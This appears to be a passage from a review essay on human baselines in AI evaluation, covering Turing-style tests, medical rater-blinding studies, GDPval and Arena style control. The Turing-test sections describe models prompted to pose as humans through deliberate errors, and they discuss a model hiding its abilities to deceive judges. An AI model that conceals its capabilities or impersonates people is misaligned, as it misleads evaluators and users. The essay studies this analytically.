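Turing also considered the reverse case, in which a man pretends to be a machine. The man would soon give himself away because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. Turing accepted that a machine might likewise think in its own way and fail the game for that reason. He called this a very strong objection to the game, but replied only that it would not matter if a machine played well anyway. He therefore treated success as informative, but did not claim that failure showed a lack of ability.

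### Two moral Turing tests

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted Turing's imitation game to ethics in 2000. In their moral Turing test, judges read moral discourse from a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. If they can't, the machine counts as morally intelligent on some definitions. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) describes the test and notes that the machine could fail because judges might recognise it by its better answers.

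Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore proposed a comparative version, in which the judge decides which set of answers is more moral instead of naming the source. The machine passes if the judge rates its answers as at least as moral as the human's.

Suppose someone asks whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair. A person writes, "Yes, I'd want to know." A machine suggests first checking that the story is true, then telling her in private. If a judge finds the machine's answer wiser but less like something a friend would say, the machine passes the comparative test but fails the original.

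Judges in the original Turing test have to look for the machine, but when researchers use the comparative version to measure preferences, the judges must not suspect that a machine is involved. So researchers who want the same people to do both have to collect the preferences first.

### Higher marks, then correct identification

Aharoni and colleagues did this with GPT-4. They chose ten short scenarios. In five, somebody did serious wrong, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint, and in the other five somebody broke a convention, for example by wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They then asked 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong.

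Two trained raters picked the best student answers based on length, the reasons given, overall quality and how far the raters agreed with them. GPT-4 received the same questions, and the researchers kept its first answer to each, so the selection favoured the students.

The researchers also removed some differences in style. GPT-4's answers were at first much longer than the students', so the researchers told it to write no more than 600 characters. Its final answers averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students'. The researchers also corrected the grammar on both sides and deleted phrases such as "In my opinion", which opened almost all of GPT-4's answers.

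The judges were 286 American adults, from a sample chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. They read each pair of answers side by side without labels, and nobody told them that a computer had written any of them. For each pair they answered ten questions, such as which writer was more intelligent or more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more, with the option of stating no preference. GPT-4 passed this comparative test, as the judges favoured it on seven of the ten questions and showed no clear preference on compassion, emotion or bias.

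The researchers then asked who had written the passages. The choices were high school students, undergraduates, philosophy graduate students or another source the participant could name. Undergraduates were the most common answer, with 153 votes. Only seven participants suggested a computer.

The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair. Participants saw the same pairs again and tried to identify the computer's answer, and they were right 71% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 58% for a case of arson to 82% for someone trying on a shirt in a shop, and was clearly above chance for nine of the ten pairs. GPT-4 had failed the original test with the same answers and the same judges.

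Only seven of the 286 participants formed a guess about AI while rating the texts, although the texts were identifiable throughout. If every participant had guessed the source while rating, a correct guess rate of 71% would have produced a bias of 0.42 times *b*, the points at stake in a guess, by the earlier formula. With only seven guessing, the bias would have been about 0.01 times *b*. A correct guess rate measured afterwards can therefore be high even when guesses barely affected the ratings.

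The count of seven may be too low, because every source on the list was human. A participant who had briefly wondered about a chatbot might still have ticked "undergraduates", which was true of half the passages. These participants also rarely talked to chatbots. Raters who are told at the start to expect AI work lack the protection these participants had from not being told.

### What gave GPT-4 away

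Aharoni and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation among others, that participants may have recognised GPT-4 because its answers seemed better. Their figures allow several checks on this explanation.

Suppose each participant guessed that the computer wrote the answer they had rated higher on some quality, and guessed at random when they had no preference. Let *L* be the average number of pairs, out of ten, in which participants favoured GPT-4 on that quality, minus the average number in which they favoured the student. The correct guess rate would then be 1/2 + *L*/20.

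| Quality | GPT-4's average lead over ten pairs | Correct guess rate from this quality alone |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 3.0 | 65% |
| Rational | 2.4 | 62% |
| Agreement with the answer | 2.1 | 61% |
| Trustworthy | 1.5 | 58% |
| Virtuous | 1.2 | 56% |
| Compassionate | 0.0 | 50% |

Participants were right 71% of the time, more often than if they had relied on any single quality. They may have weighed several qualities together, but they probably used other clues too.

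Participants' preference for GPT-4 was more than twice as strong in scenarios about serious wrongs as in those about breaches of convention. If its better answers had given it away, participants should have recognised it more easily in the first group, but they did slightly worse there (70% correct, compared with 73%). With only five scenarios of each kind, other differences between them could explain this.

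A better moral answer also reveals that a computer wrote it only to someone who expects computers to give better moral answers, and these participants did not. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the likelihood that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence at 2.6 on average. Their interest in asking a chatbot for moral advice was no higher. People with these beliefs should have attributed the better answer to the student.

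Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the clue worked through implicit attitudes rather than conscious opinions about AI's moral abilities. A simpler explanation is that people expect computers to be clever and rational, the two qualities on which GPT-4 had its largest leads. If so, the quality of GPT-4's answers did help to reveal their source, but their virtue and fairness contributed little.

Participants' explanations are harder to use. When they chose from a list of possible differences, 70% ticked word choice and 70% ticked length. Emotion came next at 58%, although the same people had found no reliable difference in emotion when they rated the passages blind. By then they had learned that one of the writers was a computer, and they may have ticked emotion because machines are commonly thought to be unfeeling. Length did help distinguish the writers on average, but a student wrote the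 longest passage.

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the journal that published the experiment, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to style. The same style could also have given the source away, though that is a separate claim. If learned-sounding wording makes an answer seem both wiser and more like a chatbot's, then GPT-4 passed the comparative test and failed the original for the same reason, and neither result would show much about its moral reasoning.

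The original experiment can't settle the matter because its passages differed in both wording and content. Aharoni and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate, since readers infer a writer's meaning from the words chosen. They recommend matching length more closely in future. That might not be enough, because Garcia and colleagues found that moral answers were still recognisable after being shortened and given typos.

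A study needs good and bad answers from each source to show whether readers are going by quality or style. Readers going by quality will attribute the good answers to the computer, whoever wrote them, while readers going by style will recognize the computer's answers whether they are good or bad. An easier check would use only the pairs in which a participant preferred the student's answer. Someone who assumes the better answer is the computer's will get those pairs wrong, but someone who goes by style will still get most of them right. Each participant in Aharoni and colleagues' study rated every pair and guessed which answer was the computer's, so this check needs no new data.

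### When readers expect less of a machine

The poetry readers mentioned earlier, in Porter and Machery's (2024) experiment, also preferred the model's work. But they guessed the source correctly only 46.6% of the time, compared with 71% for Aharoni and colleagues' participants.

The two groups of readers seem to have expected different things from a machine. Porter and Machery suggest that non-expert readers preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by a machine. The readers of moral answers attributed careful, rational prose to a computer. Both groups noticed real differences, as did the two hypothetical raters whose opposite beliefs about AI led them to guess correctly 70% and 30% of the time.

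A score below 50% is therefore not a better pass than a score of 50%. Reversing every verdict the poetry readers gave would have produced the right answer 53.4% of the time.

A model can also pass such a test and later fail it with the same poems. If readers learn that models write smooth, accessible verse, they could use those features to tell which poems a model wrote.

### Models that play a part

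Interrogators fall much further below chance in live conversations where researchers give the model a character to play. Jones and Bergen's interrogators, who chatted with a person and a model at once, chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had a humanlike persona. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports a rate of 56% for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with a persona. Without the persona, these rates dropped sharply.

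The published version of the study, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), addresses the possibility that interrogators were guessing at random, which would also give a model a score of 50%. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and interrogators chose it over the person only 23% of the time, so they could evidently recognise some machines.

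The same paper describes the test as one of indistinguishability. GPT-4.5's 73% score does not fit that description well, because interrogators distinguished the model from people quite reliably but labeled them the wrong way round. The score is still a pass by Turing's own question of how often the interrogator decides wrongly.

Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, show how much depends on the persona the model adopts. They had GPT-4o chat with students for up to five minutes under several prompts. In one prompt, they told it to write informally and make spelling and grammar mistakes, and in another to be sarcastic and moody. In a minimal prompt, their only instructions were that it was taking part in a Turing test and should persuade the interrogator that it was human. Every prompt also included a name, a location and recent news. Another 50 people then read 50 transcripts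 each and decided whether the witness was a person.

| Witness | Readers who judged it human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, informal with mistakes | 84% |
| Real people | 73% |
| GPT-4o, sarcastic | 64% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 30% |
| ELIZA | 12% |

If half the witnesses had been people and half GPT-4o, these readers would have been correct about 72% of the time with the minimal prompt and 45% with the informal one. Both prompts used the same model, which could write like a casual student but did not when the researchers only told it to seem human.

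Readers who decided that a witness was an AI often mentioned unnatural replies, excessive formality or perfect grammar, while those who decided it was a person mentioned an informal tone. One judge was completely confident that GPT-4o was human because it had used the abbreviations "hbu" and "prob". Another was just as sure that a real person was an AI, partly because the person planned to bring chips and guacamole to a Thanksgiving dinner with friends. Turing suggested that a machine could pass as human by deliberately making mistakes in arithmetic, and the informal prompt applies the same idea to spelling.

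When a judge sees only one witness at a time, a model's score should be compared with how often real people are judged human, not with the 50% expected by chance when a judge chooses between two witnesses. In Jones and Bergen's earlier *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), interrogators spoke to either a person or a machine for five minutes. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%, so GPT-4 fell short of the human rate. Given equal numbers of people and GPT-4 witnesses, the interrogators would have been right about 57% of the time.

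### The game without a time limit

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, argue that earlier tests did not follow Turing's instructions. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often when a machine plays as when a man pretends to be a woman. The standard is therefore the interrogator's error rate in the game between a man and a woman, which few researchers have run. Turing also set no time limit. The familiar five-minute limit comes from his prediction that, in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

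The researchers ran 37 games of each kind at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. Interrogators typed to two players in another room, with no time limit. The interrogators identified the man in 16 of 37 games (43%), which is consistent with chance, and GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37. The researchers conclude that the model failed and that earlier reports of success were partly due to time limits.

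The researchers' figures on time are weaker than their main result. Games with the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, and only 4 of all 74 games ended within five minutes. A game's length did not predict whether the interrogator was right, but interrogators misjudged the computer only once, so there were almost no errors to predict. Interrogators also decided when to stop, so a short game may just mean that the answer was obvious.

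In the later version of Jones and Bergen's study, the models also passed in 15-minute games. Those were slightly longer than the average game against a computer in the New Zealand study, so game length can't be the whole explanation.

The prompts may explain more. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to write formally, in no more than two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors and no needless punctuation. Rathi and colleagues' judges treated formality as a sign of AI, so the instruction to write formally may have undermined the rest of the disguise. GPT-4-Turbo is also an older model than GPT-4.5. To find the effect of time, researchers would have to give one model one persona and vary only the length of the game.

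In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems in six tasks, and ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. Three tasks used language, including conversation and word association, and three were visual, including colour estimation and object detection. Turing's problem also arises in tasks like these, because a system that found every object in a crowded photograph would imitate people badly even though it did the task well.

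AI judges have done poorly in some tests. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. GPT-4o was also less accurate than people when Rathi and colleagues asked it to read their transcripts. Desai and colleagues' best detectors did far better, but they were tested on essays, news and other ordinary texts. A model has more reason to disguise itself in a game where its task is to seem human.

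### What a pass measures

An interrogator who receives a wrong total can't tell whether the machine added correctly and hid the answer or was unable to add. Machines have done well in these games sometimes by hiding an ability and sometimes because judges excused a limitation. GPT-4o's spelling mistakes concealed its fluency. The chatbot Eugene Goostman, which the organisers of a 2014 test declared had passed, played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and Temtsin and colleagues note that this may have made judges more tolerant of its limited conversation.

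Pass rates are therefore a poor way to rank systems by ability. Interrogators who expect a machine to be competent will mistake an incompetent one for a human. In a 2023 test by Jones and Bergen, ELIZA passed more often than all four versions of GPT-3.5 and three of the eight versions of GPT-4, according to Temtsin and colleagues. They cite a news report that attributed this to people thinking ELIZA was "too bad" to be an actual AI.

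Still, passing on purpose takes skill. The model must predict what a judge expects of a person, hold back whatever exceeds it, and keep doing both when the questions are unexpected. A pass is good evidence that the model, with its prompt, can impersonate someone for the length of the test, before similar judges. Temtsin and colleagues suggest using the game as a warning sign that a machine can deceive people, and a test used that way should measure, among other things, how well the model hides its abilities.

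Passing a Turing-style test is much weaker evidence of an ability the model conceals than of its ability to imitate people. GPT-4 failed the moral test even though the same judges had preferred its answers. A version told to write shorter, clumsier answers might have passed because it would have looked more human, without reasoning any better. A researcher who wants to know whether a model reasons or calculates as well as people do has to let it give its best answers, even though those answers may reveal their source.

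## Human baselines in medicine and professional work

Some of the best evidence on blinding in human baselines comes from medicine, where several studies asked raters to guess the source of the answers they scored. These studies all tested old models, and even the 2026 papers mostly used models from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The problems with blinding are still relevant, because newer models have recognisable habits too.

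### Three studies that recorded guesses

The drug information centre at Hannover Medical School answers doctors' questions about medicines. For *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues put 70 consecutive questions from 2023 to ChatGPT 3.5. They deleted sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence" and shuffled the order of the answers. Three doctors, with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience, then compared ChatGPT's answers with the centre's.

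In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025) collected questions from the daily work of radiation oncologists. Three senior specialists and Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a 2024 model adapted for medicine, each answered 50 of these questions. The doctor who had sent in each question scored its four unlabelled answers, marked any that might harm a patient, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one.

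*Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) studied written replies to patients in an online therapy for persistent physical symptoms. Four Danish psychologists and Llama 3.1 70B, another 2024 model, replied to five invented patient messages. 54 psychologists and doctors rated the ten replies and guessed the source of each.

| Study | Raters | Median length (human, model) | Correct guesses (human texts, model texts) | Result |
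|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krichevsky and colleagues | 3 doctors | 77 and 186 words | 98.6–100% for model texts | Human answers much better |
| Dennstädt and colleagues | Doctors who had asked the questions | 17 and 36 words | 78% and 72% | No clear difference |
| Lamm and colleagues | 54 clinicians | 1,587 and 1,674 characters | 79% and 63% | Similar, with the model ahead on empathy |

### A clear win for the doctors

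In Hannover, the doctors' answers had a median quality score of 5 out of 5, and ChatGPT's had a median of 2. The three raters preferred the doctors' answer on 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 questions. They recognised ChatGPT's answer on 69, 70 and 70 questions.

Krichevsky and colleagues call this de facto unblinding and warn that it may have biased the ratings. But a rater who knew nothing about ChatGPT's style and assumed that the worse answer was the machine's would have been right 69, 68 or 70 times, so quality alone could explain nearly all the correct guesses. Length might explain many of them too, since ChatGPT typically wrote more than twice as much. The researchers did not ask the raters what they had based their guesses on.

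Prejudice against AI is unlikely to explain the whole result. When raters recognise almost every text, the bias is about as large as the penalty for seeming to be AI, so that penalty would have to be around three points on a five-point scale to explain the whole gap. In the experiment by Festor and colleagues, prominent labels lowered the ratings of AI advice by only 0.31 points. Those raters were judging relationship advice, and doctors judging drug advice may be harsher, but probably not ten times as harsh. ChatGPT also made serious mistakes, such as describing Actrapid, a type of insulin, as a painkiller. The doctors' answers were almost certainly better, though perhaps by less than the difference in scores.

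### Two close results

A bias that hardly matters in the Hannover comparison could change the result of the radiation oncology one. The specialists' answers averaged 3.63 out of 5 and the model's 3.38, a gap of 0.25 points that could be due to chance. Raters thought AI had written 72% of the model's answers and 22% of the specialists'. Because these rates differ by 50 percentage points, the bias formula gives a bias of half the penalty raters applied to answers they thought were AI. If that penalty was half a point, it accounts for the whole gap, and the specialists and the model were equal. If raters instead gave those answers an extra half point, the specialists' true lead was 0.5 points.

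Dennstädt and colleagues conclude that the model answered about as well as the specialists. The lack of a significant difference only weakly supports this, because 50 questions are too few to rule out a moderate gap. The model's answer scored below all three specialists' answers on nine questions and above all three on two. A model as good as a typical specialist should come first about as often as last. With only 11 such questions, the imbalance could be due to chance, but it suggests that the specialists answered better.

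Raters in this study recognised the model's answers 72% of the time. Averaging their success rates on human and model answers gives 75%, well above the 50% expected by chance. Their overall accuracy, about 76%, is a less useful measure because three in four answers were human, so someone who always answered "human" would have been right almost as often without ever recognising the model.

The specialists' answers became harder to recognise as they got longer, which suggests that raters used length as a clue. In the therapy study, the human and model replies were similar in length, but raters still recognised both more often than chance. In their comments, they often gave informal or uneven writing as a reason for thinking that a person had written a reply. The psychologists also wrote in Danish and a translator put their replies into English, while the model wrote directly in English, so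 any awkwardness left by the translation would have been a style cue.

The therapy replies scored almost the same for overall quality, at 4.00 for the model and 3.96 for the psychologists, but the model scored higher for empathy, at 4.31 to 4.08. Its true lead on empathy was larger if raters marked down replies they took for AI, and smaller if they were impressed that a machine seemed to have written them. Lamm and colleagues did not measure the raters' attitudes to AI, so the direction of any bias is unknown. Some raters called the model's empathy excessive or its advice generic, which may be fair but also matches common beliefs about machines.

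Asking raters to guess the source of every reply may have increased the bias. They guessed on the same page as they rated the reply, so after the first page they knew the question was coming. Even those who would not otherwise have wondered about the source then had a reason to look for clues.

### Comparing blinded with unblinded ratings

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) had five hospital doctors in Israel rate answers with and without blinding, a rough test of whether blinding matters. In the unblinded stage, each doctor put five difficult cases to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a system designed for medical questions, and rated the answers. In the blinded stage, each doctor submitted five new cases. Researchers collected answers from the same three systems, wrote a fourth themselves, and gave all four a similar layout, length and style. The doctors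 knew that one answer was human but not which one.

The median rating of the AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both the unblinded and blinded stages. This doesn't show that blinding had no effect, because the stages also differed in other ways. The blinded stage used new cases, and researchers questioned the models. In the unblinded stage, the doctors could ask the models up to ten questions about each case themselves, which may have produced better answers. Of the references that existed, 99% were relevant in the unblinded stage and 86% in the blinded one. If knowing the source lowered the ratings while better questioning raised them, the two effects could have cancelled out.

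The unblinded stage also had no human answers, so it can't show whether blinding changes the gap between people and models, which is what matters for a human baseline. A label experiment like Haverals and Martin's could measure that effect.

In the blinded stage, the doctors rated the human answers higher for reliability, new information and clarity, but the difference in overall scores could be due to chance. Ben Shitrit and colleagues do not report any guesses by the doctors about which answers came from humans and which from AI, so it is unclear whether the shared format kept the doctors blind.

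### When the longer answer wins

ChatGPT's longer answers lost in Hannover, but a longer answer won easily in a German study of physiotherapy advice. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026) took one question and a physiotherapist's reply from an online health forum, then put the question to ChatGPT-4. The physiotherapist had written about 55 words in two paragraphs, while ChatGPT wrote about 290 words, with three numbered sections and eight bullet points. Of the 224 people who rated both replies, 86% gave ChatGPT's the higher overall score for empathy and 87% for ease of understanding.

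The result was most one-sided on whether the length was appropriate, with 194 people favouring ChatGPT's reply and four favouring the physiotherapist's. The researchers acknowledge that length and structure may explain part of ChatGPT's lead. But ChatGPT also described particular exercises, while the physiotherapist only recommended a back-care programme, so some readers may have preferred the longer reply for its content.

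The paper does not say whether the participants knew who had written the replies, so the study may not have been blinded. Everyone also read the physiotherapist's reply first. Another physiotherapist might have written a 200-word reply, but the study used only one reply from each source, so even with 224 raters it can show only which of these two replies people preferred.

Krichevsky and colleagues compare their results with a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, in which raters preferred ChatGPT's replies to doctors' replies on a social media forum. The doctors' replies had a median of 52 words and ChatGPT's had 211. The difference in length was similar in Hannover, but the raters' preference was the opposite. Length can therefore help raters recognise the source without deciding which answer they prefer. The forum questions also came from patients seeking advice, while the Hannover questions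 came mostly from doctors and concerned particular patients with complicated drug treatments.

### Counting errors instead of rating satisfaction

In Hannover, the raters also recorded whether each answer contained anything false. The least experienced rater found errors in 4 of the doctors' answers and 32 of ChatGPT's. The second found errors in 5 and 23, and the most experienced found errors in 12 and 39.

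A rater's guess about whether a human or an AI wrote an answer affects an error count less than a satisfaction score. A rater can lower a satisfaction score without giving a reason, and perhaps without noticing. To report an error, the rater has to find a false statement, such as a claim that Actrapid is not a type of insulin, and another doctor can check it.

Error counts can still be biased if raters look harder for mistakes in work they think is AI-generated. Suppose two sets of answers each contain ten errors. A rater trusts the first set and finds five of its errors, but suspects that AI wrote the second, checks it more closely and finds eight. All 13 errors are real, but the count wrongly makes the second set look less accurate.

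Raters also have to agree on what counts as an error. Some of the Hannover raters counted missing information, which may partly explain why they found so many errors in the doctors' answers. Agreement was 0.49 for errors and 0.79 for quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Counting errors may therefore reduce bias but make the results less consistent, unless raters first agree on what to count.

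Reviewers also have to apply the same standard to both sides. Two other investigators chose the three most serious errors from each source, but one read the doctors' answers and the other read ChatGPT's. If one was stricter, that would look like a difference between the doctors and the model.

In the radiation oncology study, raters thought that 13% of the specialists' answers and 16% of the model's might harm a patient. These ratings are closer to satisfaction scores than to error counts, because each rater had to imagine what another doctor would do with the advice, and beliefs about AI could easily influence that judgment.

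References are easier to check, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Ben Shitrit and colleagues looked up every reference in their study and found that 65% of those from o1 did not exist, while none of those from OpenEvidence were invented. The doctors, who may not have looked up the references, were about equally satisfied with both, so a satisfaction score can miss a serious fault even when raters have no bias about the source. Checking references also misses some faults, since an answer can cite real papers and still recommend the wrong drug.

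### Professional work in GDPval

GDPval, the test of professional work described at the start, provides a much broader human baseline. Its tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and some take weeks. On the 220 tasks OpenAI released publicly, two experts judging the same comparison agreed 71% of the time.

In the original 2025 results, experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest rate of any model tested. GPT-4o won only 12.5%. Newer models have since replaced all the models in these results, so the figures don't show what AI can do now.

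Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that Grok referred to itself, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Claude often wrote in the first person. But the main paper reports no guesses about the source, so readers can't tell how often the experts recognised a model or whether doing so changed their choices.

Recognition could matter a great deal when a model's score is close to 50%. In the literary experiment by Haverals and Martin, correct labels reduced the share of people choosing GPT-4's passage by 7.5 percentage points. If recognition lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score by the same amount, its score without recognition would have been about 55%. But accountants and nurses may not share literary readers' attitudes, and experts who admire AI would raise the score of a model they recognised. The finding that GPT-4o trails the professionals is more secure, because a bias of this size would still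 leave its 12.5% score far below half.

GDPval also found black squares in more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced. The squares made the documents look worse and could also identify the model to anyone who had seen several. The researchers then prompted GPT-5 to avoid unusual characters, check the appearance of its files and write less. The black squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. Most of the improvement may have come from better work, but some may have come from experts no longer recognising the model. These two effects can't be separated without a record of which work the experts thought came from the model.

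The experts' written reasons help show which losses were deserved. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they had not followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting. Gemini and Grok often promised files that they did not provide. A missing spreadsheet is a fault whether a human or a model did the task, but an expert's opinion of AI can affect whether they think a slide looks unprofessional.

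A win rate also doesn't show how bad a loss was. When other experts reviewed the work GPT-5 had lost with, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the human's. They called about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and in 23% of cases they thought GPT-5's work was better. These reviews may not have been blinded, because the categories refer to "the model completion", which suggests that the reviewers knew which work was the model's.

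### What reviewers and guidelines ask for

Weak human baselines are common well beyond medicine. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviews 115 human baselines used to evaluate AI models and finds that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure reliably how people and models differ. It also offers a checklist for designing and reporting better baselines.

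*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives advice on blinding graders in trials that randomly give some people access to AI and compare their results with those of people without it. These graders face the same problem as raters in a human baseline, because AI help can leave traces in the finished work. The paper recommends removing identifying data from the files, shuffling the work and using graders who have no other role in the study. It also recommends reporting who was blinded and how well the graders agreed.

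The Hannover study followed much of this advice, but its three raters were also co-authors. The item on blinding does not include checking whether graders could recognise AI work from its style or quality, or recording their guesses. A study could therefore follow all of the advice even if its graders recognised every text, as the Hannover raters nearly did.

### People with less time or less reason to write

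A human baseline can also be flawed before any rater sees the answers. If people write in a hurry while a model writes at length, the comparison measures effort as well as ability. Blinding becomes harder too, because a rushed answer may be worse and easier to recognise.

The physiotherapist was answering a stranger on a forum and had no reason to write a full consultation. The radiation oncologists were unpaid, and were told to imagine a question from a colleague and choose how much detail to give. Half of their answers were shorter than about 17 words, which may be all that a colleague needs. The model was told to answer very briefly, but it still wrote about twice as much.

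Unequal effort can also favour people. In Hannover, a doctor or pharmacist typically spent 30 minutes to two hours on an answer, which a senior doctor then approved. ChatGPT received the question as the doctor who asked it had typed it in German, with unexplained abbreviations and no further instructions. Doctors at the centre knew the abbreviations and the kind of answer their colleagues expected.

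Lamm and colleagues came closer to equal conditions. They gave the psychologists and the model the same summary of the treatment and asked both for 800–1,200 characters. The psychologists had up to 30 minutes per message and took about 18. Both usually exceeded the limit, but by similar amounts. The conditions still weren't identical, because the researchers had revised the model's prompt after seeing trial replies, while the psychologists had no trial round.

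No single time limit for human experts is fair for every purpose. Suppose a specialist's answers would score 3.6 after two minutes of work and 4.2 after twenty, while a model's answers score 3.9. The model would beat the specialist if the comparison allowed two minutes, as in a busy clinic, but lose if it allowed twenty, as on a quiet afternoon. Both comparisons are valid, but readers can't tell from the claim that a model "beats specialists" how much time the specialists had.

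Published human baselines often lack details about how people were tested. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests of models that interpret images. Of the 49 that included a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for the people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, recommends reporting the number of people, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use.

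Time limits don't show how hard people tried. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends recording when participants start and finish, how long they are inactive and how often they revise their work. Knowing about the comparison can also change how hard they try. The guidelines warn that people without AI may work harder to prove they can match it, or lose heart and do less. People who know they are writing a human baseline might react either way.

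### People who secretly use AI

If some people in a human baseline use AI to write their answers, the study partly compares AI with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that this is likely in online studies because AI tools are freely available, but does not estimate how often it happens.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose that a share *c* of the supposedly human answers come from the same model as the other side, and that the people submit them unchanged. Only the remaining share, 1 − *c*, can differ from the model's answers, so

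measured quality gap = (1 − *c*) × true quality gap

When some of the human answers secretly come from the model, the measured quality gap shrinks, and the total variation distance (TV), which sets the highest possible accuracy at guessing the source, shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the model's answers are truly better by 0.5 points and the TV is 0.6, so the best guesser would be right 80% of the time. If 30% of the human answers come from the model, the measured gap falls to 0.35 points and the best guesser's accuracy falls to 71%.

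Secret AI use therefore contaminates the human baseline and makes the blinding look more effective than it is. A correct guess rate near 50% may mean that the researchers hid the source well, or that AI wrote many of the "human" texts. A rater who correctly recognises one of these texts as AI is marked wrong. The calculation is less exact if people edit the AI's answers or use a different model, but the texts labelled human will still be partly the work of AI.

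Dennstädt and colleagues banned their specialists from using generative AI, and Ben Shitrit and colleagues did the same for the researchers who wrote the human answers. Neither paper describes any monitoring of the ban. Both studies allowed online searches, so even a participant trying to follow the ban may have come across an AI summary at the top of the results.

Researchers can record participants' screens, block access to AI tools or have people write under supervision. They can also check the finished texts with a strong model. The best detectors tested by Desai and colleagues would catch most answers copied whole, but they were less reliable when people had retold a model's ideas in their own words. Texts from before late 2022 are much less likely to contain AI writing, as Bakhshi recognised when choosing essays. But a model may have been trained on those texts, which could give it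 an unfair advantage on the same tasks.

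## Preference evaluations and the statistical control of style

The physiotherapy study could not show how much of the longer reply's win came from its length. With thousands of votes on many pairs of answers, researchers can try to estimate this. *Style control* uses a statistical model to estimate preferences while holding measured style differences constant. It comes from leaderboards that rank AI models against one another, which is easier than comparing models with people.

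### From votes to a ranking

A leaderboard that only counted wins would reward models for meeting weak opponents. Arena avoids this with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. It gives each model a strength and assumes that

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B

The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If the gap in strength is *s*, A's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A's chance is 50% when the gap is 0 and 73% when it is 1.

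Suppose A beats B two times in three, and B beats C three times in four, so the odds are 2 to 1 and 3 to 1. Adding log-odds means multiplying odds, so A should beat C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. Real votes never fit together this neatly, so a computer finds the strengths that fit them best. Leaderboards usually convert these strengths to the chess rating scale, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

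Style control adds terms to the same equation:

log-odds that A beats B = *s* + *c*₁ × length difference + *c*₂ × headings difference + *c*₃ × lists difference + *c*₄ × bold difference

Each coefficient *c* measures how strongly the votes follow that feature, and the computer estimates the coefficients together with the strengths. LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena (then called Chatbot Arena), introduced these terms to the site in *Does style matter?* (2024). It divided each difference by the sum of the two answers' values. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts as much larger between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

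### A lead that shrinks

In an invented example, voters compare models A and B 1,000 times. A usually writes more.

| Longer answer | Votes | Votes for A | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 800 | 585 | 73% |
| B's | 200 | 71 | 36% |
| Total | 1,000 | 656 | 66% |

For simplicity, let the length difference be +1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is, and ignore the other features. In the first row, odds of 585 to 215 give log-odds of about 1.0, so *s* + *c* = 1.0. In the second, odds of 71 to 129 give about −0.6, so *s* − *c* = −0.6. The strength gap *s* is therefore 0.2 and the length coefficient *c* is 0.8.

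If the answers were equal in length, the length term would be zero and A would win 55% of the time. Its lead would fall from about 112 Elo points to 35. Most of the original lead came from A writing the longer answer in four of every five comparisons.

### What happened on Chatbot Arena

LMSYS fitted the model to Chatbot Arena's votes with all four features, then with formatting alone and with length alone.

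| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

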